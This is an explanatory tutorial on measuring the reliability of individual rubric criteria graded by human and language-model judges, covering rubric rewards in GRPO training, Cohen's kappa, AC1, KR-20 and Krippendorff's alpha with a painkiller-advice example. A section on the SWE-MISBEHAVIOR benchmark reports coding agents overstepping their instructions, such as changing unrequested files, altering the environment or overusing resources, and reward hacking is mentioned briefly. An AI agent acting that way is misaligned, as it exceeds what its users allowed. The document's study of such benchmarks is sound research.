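# Measuring the reliability of individual rubric criteria with human and language-model raters

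## Rubric criteria, raters and what reliability means

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer, such as an essay, a summary or a reply to a medical question. Each criterion states one requirement, and a rater marks it as met or unmet, or scores it on a short scale. Teachers have long graded essays this way, and developers of language models adopted rubrics because much of what people ask a model has no answer key. A program can check a sum, for example, but not whether advice about a medicine is safe. The rater may be a person or a second language model. A language model used as a rater, with a given prompt and settings, is called a judge.

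A verdict is a rater's mark on one criterion for one response. Two raters may give different verdicts on the same response, and the same rater may give different verdicts when grading it twice. This happens more often with some criteria than others. An average over the whole rubric can hide a criterion whose verdicts are little better than chance, so it is useful to measure the reliability of each criterion separately.

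Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether it is safe to drink alcohol while taking a painkiller, and the rubric for grading the answer has three criteria. The alcohol warning criterion, "Warns against alcohol", is fairly concrete. The referral criterion, "Recommends a doctor or pharmacist", is concrete too, but nearly every answer meets it. The tone criterion, "Reassuring in tone", is vague, so one reader finds "a single glass is unlikely to hurt you" reassuring and another finds it careless.

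### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a score, the reward, determines which ones training makes more likely. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and gave each criterion a weight. A judge then gave a separate verdict on every criterion, and the reward was the weighted average of the verdicts:

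$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *k* the number of criteria and *w<sub>j</sub>* the weight of criterion *j*. The verdict *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. If the rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives the usual reward for a mathematics problem, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

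Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the alcohol warning is essential, the referral important and tone optional, the weights add up to 2.0. An answer that warns and refers but sounds cold earns a reward of 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. Changing the verdict on tone moves the reward by 0.15, compared with 0.5 for the warning.

Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add the absolute value of the weight to a response's score when the judge finds the fault absent. Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative weights by wording faults positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. That method produces no verdicts on individual criteria,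 so nobody can check afterwards whether a particular criterion, such as tone, worked as intended.

Both groups fed the reward into group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model in training writes several responses to the same prompt, called rollouts; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. The judge scores them all, and the algorithm turns each reward *r<sub>i</sub>* into an advantage:

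$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation run over the rollouts to that one prompt. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second trained model to estimate what reward to expect; GRPO uses the group's average instead. Four invented rollouts to the painkiller question show the arithmetic:

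| Rollout | Alcohol warning | Referral | Tone | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | −1.25 |

All four responses meet the referral criterion, so it adds 0.35 to every reward and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. A and B differ only on tone. If the judge's verdicts on tone are erratic, the preference for A that the model learns will be erratic too.

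### The table of verdicts

To study reliability one needs more than a single judge's verdicts. The data form a table with one row per verdict, and each row records the response, the criterion, the rater and the run, meaning the occasion on which that rater did the marking. A few rows might look like this, with a pharmacist as the human rater:

| Response | Criterion | Rater | Run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
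| B | Alcohol warning | Judge | 1 | met |
| B | Alcohol warning | Pharmacist | 1 | met |
| B | Tone | Judge | 1 | unmet |
| B | Tone | Judge | 2 | met |
| B | Tone | Pharmacist | 1 | met |
| C | Tone | Judge | 1 | met |
| C | Tone | Pharmacist | 1 | unmet |

Each method for measuring reliability makes a different comparison in this table. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, compares two raters' verdicts on one criterion response by response, such as those of the judge's first run and the pharmacist on B's tone. Krippendorff's alpha does the same for a panel of any size, even when some raters skipped some responses. Test-retest consistency compares runs by the same rater. Here the judge reversed its own verdict on B's tone. Generalizability theory uses the whole table to estimate how much of the variance in the verdicts comes from each source, or facet, such as raters, criteria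 or runs, and how much comes from their combinations. Checking whether verdicts are right requires another column, for gold labels, which are reference verdicts that researchers treat as correct. These usually come from experts or from the way the data were built.

If both raters marked all four rollouts on all three criteria twice, the table would have 48 rows and no gaps. Statisticians call this design fully crossed. Language-model judges make it practical. For example, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, crossed judges with essays and repeated runs in over 100,000 scoring events. Tables of human verdicts usually have gaps, because people seldom mark the same answer twice and each person marks only some of the answers.

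When a rubric is written for a single prompt, a training step with 16 rollouts yields only 16 verdicts from one judge on each criterion, which is a small sample for estimating that criterion's reliability. A firmer estimate requires sampling more responses to that prompt or studying criteria that recur across prompts.

Two public datasets suit this work. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations in which a grader scores a model's responses against criteria written by physicians. To check the grading, it also includes 60,896 met-or-unmet verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 recurring criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that these verdicts cover 29,511 separate cases, with a median of two physicians per case.

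*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 models produced for 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build on each other), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance.

### Reliability, accuracy, validity and severity

In *Test Reliability*, Livingston (2018) defines the reliability of test scores as their consistency across testing occasions, editions of the test and raters. In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) define it more generally as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure, and add that no single definition of a replication is correct for every purpose. The investigator decides what may vary. For a rubric criterion, a replication could be another run of the same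 judge, a different judge, or a pharmacist in the judge's place. The alcohol warning criterion might get consistent scores across runs of the same judge but a different score from a pharmacist, so a reliability figure means little unless we know what varied.

Classical test theory, the oldest of the formal accounts, writes an observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus a random error *E*. Since the error is independent of the true score, the variance of *X* is the sum of the variances of *T* and *E*. The reliability coefficient is the share of that sum that comes from true scores:

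$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(E)}$$

Lee and Harris explain that "true score" means the average score over replications, and that the theory deliberately avoids treating it as the real quality of the thing measured. The name is therefore misleading. If a judge wrongly marks a response as meeting the alcohol-warning criterion on every run, the response's true score over runs is 1 and the measurement error is zero.

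The coefficient also depends on the responses being rated. When nearly all of them meet the referral criterion, true scores vary little, so a few inconsistent verdicts can lower the coefficient substantially.

Accuracy is the extent to which verdicts match the true values. In practice, researchers count how many verdicts match the gold labels, so the figure is only as good as the labels. Validity is broader and concerns how well the verdicts capture what the criterion was meant to capture. Suppose the experts who supplied gold labels for tone took "reassuring" to mean "polite". A judge could match every label and still miss whether the answer would calm a worried patient.

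Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, applied the concepts of reliability and validity from educational testing to the evaluation of generated text. They tie reliability to random errors, which balance out over repeated measurements, and validity to systematic errors, which persist. Averaging ten runs of a judge therefore reduces random error but does not correct a misreading that recurs on every run.

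Poor reliability limits one kind of evidence for validity, the correlation between a judge's scores and an expert's. This correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the judge's and the expert's reliabilities. If the judge's reliability is 0.64 and the expert's is 0.81, the correlation can be at most 0.72, however well the judge understands the criterion.

Good reliability doesn't guarantee that judgments are correct. Suppose a fifth answer to the patient reads: "Alcohol and this painkiller are both broken down in the liver. Many people have a glass of wine while taking it." Two judges mark the alcohol warning as met because the answer discusses alcohol and the liver, and both do so again on a second run. Both are wrong each time, since the answer contains no warning.

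Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued this kind of mistake, in which a judge checks that a response is on the right topic but overlooks the precise claim. It made up a similar share of the errors of a weak judge and a strong one. The two judges may not have made it on the same responses, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that a second judge's agreement counts as independent confirmation.

Severity is a rater's tendency to mark lower or higher than other raters across all responses. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates it with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners. For rater *r* scoring summary *i* on quality *j*, the model gives the log-odds of a score of *c* + 1 rather than *c*:

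$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)}=q_i-(s_r+b_j+t_c)$$

The terms are the overall merit of the summary (*q*), the severity of the rater (*s*), the difficulty of scoring well on that quality (*b*) and the difficulty of the step from one score to the next (*t*). Separating them matters because a criterion's pass rate, the share of responses marked as meeting it, can be low for several reasons. For example, the pharmacist marking the answers may be strict on every criterion, or that criterion may be hard to meet whoever does the marking.

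Measures based only on ranking miss differences in severity, a central criticism in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Two raters can put essays in the same order and still fail very different numbers of students. Borgohain and Mariathas call such consistent differences in leniency "level noise" and distinguish them from "pattern noise", where raters respond differently to particular cases.

A judge's severity can affect GRPO even when the same judge scores all the rollouts for a prompt. Subtracting the group's mean score removes a constant shift, but severity rarely shifts met-or-unmet verdicts by a constant. A stricter judge changes the verdict on borderline answers from met to unmet and leaves clear ones alone, which changes the differences between rollouts.

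### Agreement, self-agreement and internal consistency

The word "consistent" can refer to three properties of a table of verdicts. Two of them are agreement between raters, where different raters mark the same response on the same criterion, and test-retest consistency, which concerns a single rater. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) defines test-retest consistency for judges as agreement with itself across independent re-evaluations of the same items, and calls it necessary but insufficient. A judge that answers "unmet" to everything, for example, agrees with itself perfectly. Two raters can also be consistent individually and still disagree with each other, as when the judge always interprets a response as reassuring and the pharmacist always interprets it as careless.

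Internal consistency compares criteria with one another and needs only one rater. It is high when the criteria rank responses alike, so that an answer that meets one tends to meet the rest. For met-or-unmet verdicts the usual coefficient is KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the pass rate of criterion *j*, and *σ*² is the variance, across responses, of the number of criteria met. In the four rollouts above, the pass rates are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the sum of *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) is 0.5. The responses meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 criteria, so the variance is also 0.5 and KR-20 is zero. This is because, in these four answers, warning against alcohol is uncorrelated with sounding reassuring. The judge may still have marked every cell correctly.

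*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point with a real judge. For the same responses, KR-20 was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on gold verdicts, which contain no scoring error. The coefficient gave information about the collection of responses and criteria, but almost none about the judge.

High internal consistency can be a bad sign. It may come from a halo effect, in which a rater's general liking for an answer influences the score on every criterion. It may also mean that some criteria measure the same thing. Educational testers usually want the questions on a test to correlate, but *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats highly correlated criteria as a defect, because a weighted sum then rewards the same merit more than once.

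## Agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare two raters is to count how often their verdicts match. Suppose the judge and the pharmacist each mark 100 answers to the painkiller question, and their verdicts on the referral criterion match 90 times. Because nearly every answer recommends seeing a doctor or pharmacist, two raters could match about that often by marking "met" almost every time without reading the answers.

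The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that judged whether caesarean sections were appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If two members each called a random 80% of the operations appropriate, they would agree on about 68% by chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The panel's percentages therefore mean little unless we also know how many operations each member called appropriate.

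Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, designed kappa to take the pass rates into account.

### From a two-by-two table to kappa

The table below sorts 100 invented responses by the verdicts that the judge and the pharmacist gave on the alcohol warning criterion.

| | Pharmacist: met | Pharmacist: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Judge: unmet | 5 | 45 | 50 |
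| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The verdicts match on 45 + 45 = 90 responses, so the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.90.

The next step is to find the chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>*, which is what the two pass rates would produce by themselves. Imagine shuffling the pharmacist's verdicts among the 100 responses. Half of them would still be "met", but they would no longer have anything to do with the answers. Since the judge also marks half the responses as met, the two would both say "met" on about 25 responses and both say "unmet" on another 25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. With *p<sub>J</sub>* for the judge's pass rate and *p<sub>P</sub>* for the pharmacist's, the general formula is

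$$p_e=p_J\,p_P+(1-p_J)(1-p_P)$$

Perfect agreement would lie 1 − *p<sub>e</sub>* above this baseline. Kappa is the share of that distance that the raters cover:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.80$$

Kappa is 1 when every verdict matches, 0 when the verdicts match only as often as expected if each rater's verdicts were randomly shuffled across items, and negative when they match less often than that. This baseline is called chance agreement, but the term does not imply that either rater was guessing.

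The same calculation for all three criteria, again with invented numbers, gives:

| Criterion | Both met | Both unmet | Only judge met | Only pharmacist met | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol warning | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Referral | 88 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |
| Tone | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |

The raters have the same raw agreement on the warning and the referral, but on the referral they would agree 87% of the time by chance. They could exceed that by at most 13 percentage points, and they exceed it by three.

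With a sample of only 100 responses, these kappa estimates are imprecise. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, corrected earlier formulas that tended to overstate the standard error. Their formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the warning, 0.22 to 0.58 for tone and −0.09 to 0.56 for referral. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether referral or tone is the less reliable criterion.

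A large-sample formula for kappa's confidence interval is also unreliable when one cell of the table holds only two responses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend the bootstrap instead, which recomputes kappa on many random resamples of the data. They advise resampling whole responses with all their criteria, because one misreading by a judge often affects several verdicts on the same response. Resampling single verdicts as if they were independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

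### Weighted kappa for ordered scales

If raters score tone from 0 (cold) through 1 (neutral) to 2 (reassuring), scores of 1 and 2 are closer than scores of 0 and 2, but ordinary kappa counts both pairs simply as disagreements. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, gave each kind of disagreement its own weight:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here *o<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of responses that one rater scored *i* and the other *j*, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is the share expected by chance. The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is zero when the scores match. Linear weights grow with the distance between the scores, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that distance. On a met-or-unmet criterion, all disagreements are the same size, so the formula gives ordinary kappa.

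Suppose the two raters score tone on 100 responses, and each gives 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos:

| Distance between scores | Observed | Expected by chance | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 34% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 48% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 2 | 4 |

Unweighted kappa is 0.45. With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 0.32 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.40 and the expected disagreement is 0.48 + 2 × 0.18 = 0.84, so kappa is 0.52. With quadratic weights, the observed and expected disagreements are 0.48 and 1.20, and kappa rises to 0.60. All three values come from the same scores, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the weights are reported.

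Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, used Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights to check a rubric for chatbot advice. Raters scored each response from 0 to 3 on three criteria to identify responses that comfort users instead of helping them. To score the severity of this problem, they mentally deleted every purely supportive sentence and asked whether useful advice remained. Two outside raters scored 191 responses, with weighted kappas of 0.89 for serving the user's goal, 0.89 for acknowledging practical obstacles and 0.79 for severity. GPT-4.1 scored 4,134 responses, and its kappas against the authors' average scores were lower, at 0.71, 0.80 and 0.64, with severity again the lowest.

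### How pooling hides weak criteria

Researchers often report one kappa for a whole rubric. They can calculate kappa for each criterion and take the mean, or they can pool all the verdicts into one table and calculate kappa once. The two methods can give quite different results.

Pooling the three tables above gives 300 pairs of verdicts. Both raters marked the criterion met in 168 pairs and unmet in 82, and they split 25 times in each direction. Agreement is therefore 250/300, or 83%. Each rater's pass rate is 193/300, or 64%, so chance agreement is 54% and kappa is 0.64. The mean of the three separate kappas is only 0.48, and two of the three criteria are well below the pooled kappa.

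About half the gap comes from the differing pass rates. The pooled kappa uses the chance agreement expected if both raters marked every criterion as met 64% of the time, but they mark referral as met 93% of the time and the other two criteria 50% of the time. This shared pattern raises the pooled kappa, although it shows only that the raters can tell one criterion from another. Using the average chance agreement of the three separate criteria, 62%, lowers kappa to 0.56. The rest of the gap arises because pooling gives little weight to a criterion with nearly constant verdicts, and here that criterion, referral, has the lowest kappa.

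Pooled kappa can be misleadingly high. In an extreme case, two raters ignore the responses and independently mark one criterion as met at random 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Kappa is zero on each criterion, but in the pooled table the raters agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The pooled kappa is therefore 0.64, the same as in the painkiller example.

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with one easy criterion, which 80% of responses meet (kappa 0.9), and one hard criterion, which 5% meet (kappa 0.2). The mean kappa is 0.55. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, but it is 0.89 if both criteria have the same number of verdicts and both raters pass the same share of responses on each criterion. They recommend reporting the pooled kappa, the mean kappa, and the kappa for a single pass-or-fail verdict on each whole response. However, the mean of 0.48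 in the painkiller example doesn't show that agreement is strong on the warning criterion and weak on the referral criterion.

*Pothen* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell where a cultural object comes from, reports 89.46% agreement and a kappa of 0.787 between its judge and human labels. It states that the kappa pools verdicts across fields, objects and models, and it selects the judge with the highest pooled kappa, which could favor one that is weak in a particular field.

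### The prevalence paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described cases in which raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is still low. This happens when one verdict is far more common than the other, as with referral, and statisticians call it the prevalence paradox. As the pass rate approaches 0 or 100%, chance agreement approaches 100%. This narrows the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement, so each disagreement lowers kappa more.

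Kappa then depends on a few responses. In the referral table, both raters marked two responses as lacking a referral. If there had been four such responses and 86 that both raters marked as met, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.39. With no such responses and 90 that both marked as met, kappa would be −0.05.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which raters with different pass rates can get a higher kappa than raters with similar ones. Suppose the pharmacist marks 60 of 100 answers as met and agrees with each of two judges on 60 answers. The first judge marks 70 as met, which makes chance agreement 54% and kappa 0.13. The second marks only 30 as met, so chance agreement falls to 46% and kappa rises to 0.26, even though this judge's pass rate is much further from the pharmacist's.

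Weighted kappa has the same problem with lopsided scores on ordered scales. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored summaries of legal issues and gave almost all of them a 4 or a 5. Their scores for the form of the summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, with both linear and quadratic weights, because the agreement expected by chance was about 81%, slightly higher than the observed agreement.

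### Prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1

Two common alternatives keep the form of kappa but change the baseline. Prevalence-adjusted kappa, also known as PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one half for met-or-unmet verdicts:

$$\text{PABAK}=\frac{p_o-0.5}{1-0.5}=2p_o-1$$

Referral then scores 0.80, the same as the alcohol warning. But PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it adds no information beyond the percentage.

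The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the average *π* of the two raters' pass rates:

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_e'}{1-p_e'},\qquad p_e'=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

The reasoning behind AC1 is that chance agreements happen only when raters guess, and that someone who guesses says "met" about half the time. Heavily one-sided verdicts therefore suggest that the raters seldom guessed. For referral, *π* is 0.93, so the baseline is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, compared with 0.87 for kappa. This gives an AC1 of 0.89. At a pass rate of 50% the two baselines are equal, so AC1 equals kappa, at 0.80 for the warning and 0.40 for tone.

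The choice of coefficient also matters with real rubrics. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators answered "yes" to a criterion called "Complete" in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, although both values correspond to raw agreement of about 88%.

Defenders of AC1 say that kappa can be low because of the data the raters happen to receive, not because of how they rate it. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure for this reason. It compares human and GPT-4o verdicts on whether documents are relevant to a search. In groups of documents where nearly all the verdicts were the same, kappa fell toward zero, while AC1 still distinguished better agreement from worse. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to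 sample than several versions of kappa.

Kappa can change with the share of responses that meet the criterion, even when the raters' skill does not. Suppose two raters each have an 85% chance of marking a response correctly, whether or not it meets the criterion, and make their mistakes independently. If half the responses truly meet the criterion, kappa is 0.49. If 93% do, kappa drops to 0.20. With the same change, AC1 rises from 0.49 to 0.63, while PABAK stays at 0.49.

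Kappa's defenders reply that nearly constant verdicts give little evidence that raters can tell responses apart. If two raters each mark a random 93% of answers as met without reading them, their kappa is zero but their AC1 is 0.85, not far below the judge and the pharmacist's 0.89 on referral. A high AC1 could therefore conceal a strong habit of answering "met". A supporter of AC1 would answer that real raters do not behave like this, but such a habit is a realistic fault in a judge. *Multi-Label Agreement* also reports Vach and Gerke's (2023) warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate.

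Much of the dispute goes away once we specify the question. Raw agreement directly measures how often a second rater would give the same verdict, and AC1 stays close to it for one-sided criteria. Kappa is a better guide to whether a criterion consistently separates good responses from bad ones, because it falls when the responses differ little on the criterion, as does the reliability coefficient in classical test theory. For the referral criterion, a low kappa may simply mean that the sample contains too few answers without a referral. Such a criterion seldom affects training, because it gives most rollouts the same score. The remedy is to collect more responses that fail it and measure again.

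### Rare violations in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR

Safety rubrics often look for faults that seldom occur. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their instructions, for example by changing files that nobody asked them to change. Judges mark four of its criteria. To check these judges, three people marked 200 agent runs, and the majority verdict served as the human label. Two of the criteria flag unnecessary changes to the computing environment and excessive use of resources:

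| Judge | Environment: agreement | Environment: kappa | Resources: agreement | Resources: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 48.0% | 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the kappas below zero mainly to the prevalence paradox, since violations were rare. That explanation is correct but incomplete. Claude disagreed with the human majority on four of the 200 runs for each criterion. If the kappas come from the same labels as the percentages, a value of −0.01 is possible only if Claude and the majority never flagged the same run. In that case, the majority flagged at most three runs on each criterion, and the 98% agreement consists entirely of runs that neither flagged.

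By the same arithmetic, the human majority cleared every run that Gemini-3-Flash flagged on these two criteria. Do and colleagues still chose this model, which had the highest average agreement, as the benchmark's judge. It then flagged environment violations in up to 53% of runs in one setting. Those verdicts may be right, but the check included almost no confirmed violations to test the model on. A better check would include more runs with violations that people had already confirmed.

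The paradox does not explain every low value in the study. DeepSeek agreed with people on only 48% of runs for resource use because it flagged more than 100 runs that people had cleared. Gemini agreed with people on 96.5% of runs about whether an agent read the right files, with a kappa of 0.85. Claude agreed with people on 85% of runs, but its kappa was only 0.08. Gemini's result shows that there were real differences to detect, so Claude's low kappa is informative.

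*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports exact percentage agreement alongside the chance-corrected coefficients because its labels are skewed. Some settings, for example, had almost no refusals. Reading both figures helps distinguish judges that really disagree from those whose kappa is low because one label dominates.

### The Landis–Koch labels

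Papers often describe kappa in words, usually with the labels proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977): slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch chose these boundaries by opinion, without offering evidence. Fleiss later proposed different ones, calling values below 0.40 poor and those above 0.75 excellent. The referral criterion's kappa of 0.23 is therefore fair on Landis and Koch's scale but poor on Fleiss's.

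The labels also don't account for the pass rate or the number of points on the scale, both of which change kappa even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. If the labels were applied to AC1, referral would change from "fair" to "almost perfect" even though the verdicts are the same.

Comparing a judge's kappa with the agreement between people on the same task is much more informative than giving it a verbal label. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the human annotators' mean kappa was 0.801, and a judge counted as human-like if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of that mean. The judges that passed scored from 0.781 to 0.816. The paper also describes them as on the boundary between "substantial" and "almost perfect".

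### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed how 24 papers on language-model judges report agreement, and worked out which coefficients carry separate information. For met-or-unmet verdicts, five familiar ones always give the same number: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Listing several of them makes one piece of evidence look like many. (This applies only to binary verdicts. On graded scales the correlations differ, and most of the papers that reported more than one used graded scales.)

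Kappa equals phi when the two raters have the same pass rate and is closer to zero when they do not, so the gap between the two coefficients reflects a difference in severity. But the gap can be small even when the pass rates are far apart. Suppose the pharmacist marks 50 of 100 answers as met, and a stricter judge marks 30 of those 50 and no others. The pass rates differ by 20 percentage points, yet kappa is 0.60 and phi is 0.65. Neither coefficient shows which rater is stricter, because swapping the counts for the two kinds of disagreement leaves both unchanged. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to publish the two-by-two table, or at least precision (how many of the judge's "met" verdicts are right) and recall (how many of the truly met responses the judge finds).

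Their checklist also covers two special cases. In the first, one rater gives every response the same verdict, so the correlations are undefined and kappa is uninformative. They recommend listing such a criterion with its counts and marking the coefficient as not available, since dropping the criterion or entering a zero would mislead readers. In the second, raters may answer "cannot assess". In their example of 100 responses, each rater gives this answer 20 times. Kappa is 0.42 if researchers exclude those responses, 0.39 if they count the answer as "unmet" and 0.37 if they treat it as a third category. Researchers should therefore report which method they used and how often raters abstained.

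When one column of the table holds gold labels, agreement may be the wrong thing to measure. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. They prefer balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases the judge catches and the share of negative cases it clears. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Judge B has higher raw accuracy and a higher kappa (0.42 to 0.38), but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

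Their reason is that developers use such judges to compare models. If two models differ in how often they violate the policy, the difference measured with Judge A will on average be 61% of the true difference, and with Judge B 49%. This argument assumes that the gold labels are correct. If the gold labels for tone are one pharmacist's opinion, they are a second rater's verdicts, and kappa describes the comparison more accurately.

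## Agreement in a panel with Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement across a whole panel as a single figure, using every response that at least two raters marked. Cohen's kappa compares only two raters. It can be averaged over all the pairs in a larger panel, but if some verdicts are missing, each pair's kappa may be based on a different set of responses. Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort newspaper articles, speeches or broadcasts into categories.

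### A worked case

Alpha counts disagreement where kappa counts agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement *D<sub>o</sub>* measures how much raters differ on the same response. The expected disagreement *D<sub>e</sub>* measures how much two verdicts drawn at random from all the panel's verdicts would differ. Alpha is 1 when the raters never disagree and 0 when verdicts on the same response differ as much as randomly drawn ones.

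Suppose two judges and the pharmacist mark four answers on the tone criterion (1 for met, 0 for unmet), and the pharmacist skips the last one:

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | missing |

The next step is a coincidence table, which counts pairs of verdicts on the same response. Each pair is entered twice, once in each order, so the table is symmetric and doesn't record who gave which verdict. A response with *m* verdicts has *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, and each counts for 1/(*m* − 1), so the response adds *m* to the table's total.

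Response 1 has six met–met pairs that each count as one half, so it adds 3 to the met–met cell. Response 2 adds 1 to met–met and 1 to each of the mixed cells. Response 3 adds 1 to unmet–unmet and 1 to each mixed cell. Response 4 has only two verdicts, so its two unmet–unmet pairs each count as 1 and add 2 to unmet–unmet.

| | Met | Unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Unmet | 2 | 3 | 5 |
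| Total | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The mixed cells hold 4 of the 11 verdicts, so *D<sub>o</sub>* is 4/11. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the chance of getting one "met" and one "unmet", in either order, when drawing two of the 11 verdicts without replacement. That chance is 2 × (6/11) × (5/10) = 6/11. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/6 = 0.33.

### Ordered and interval scales

On a graded scale, some disagreements are larger than others. Alpha handles this with a distance function, δ², that gives each pair of scores *c* and *k* a weight:

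$$D_o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,k}o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck},\qquad D_e=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c,k}n_c\,n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}$$

Here *o<sub>ck</sub>* is a cell of the coincidence table, *n<sub>c</sub>* and *n<sub>k</sub>* are its row and column totals, and *n* is the grand total. For unordered categories, such as met and unmet, the distance is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't. For an interval scale, where the steps are equal in size, the distance is the squared difference (*c* − *k*)². Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that interval alpha is one minus the ratio of the variance among scores for the same response to the variance among all scores.

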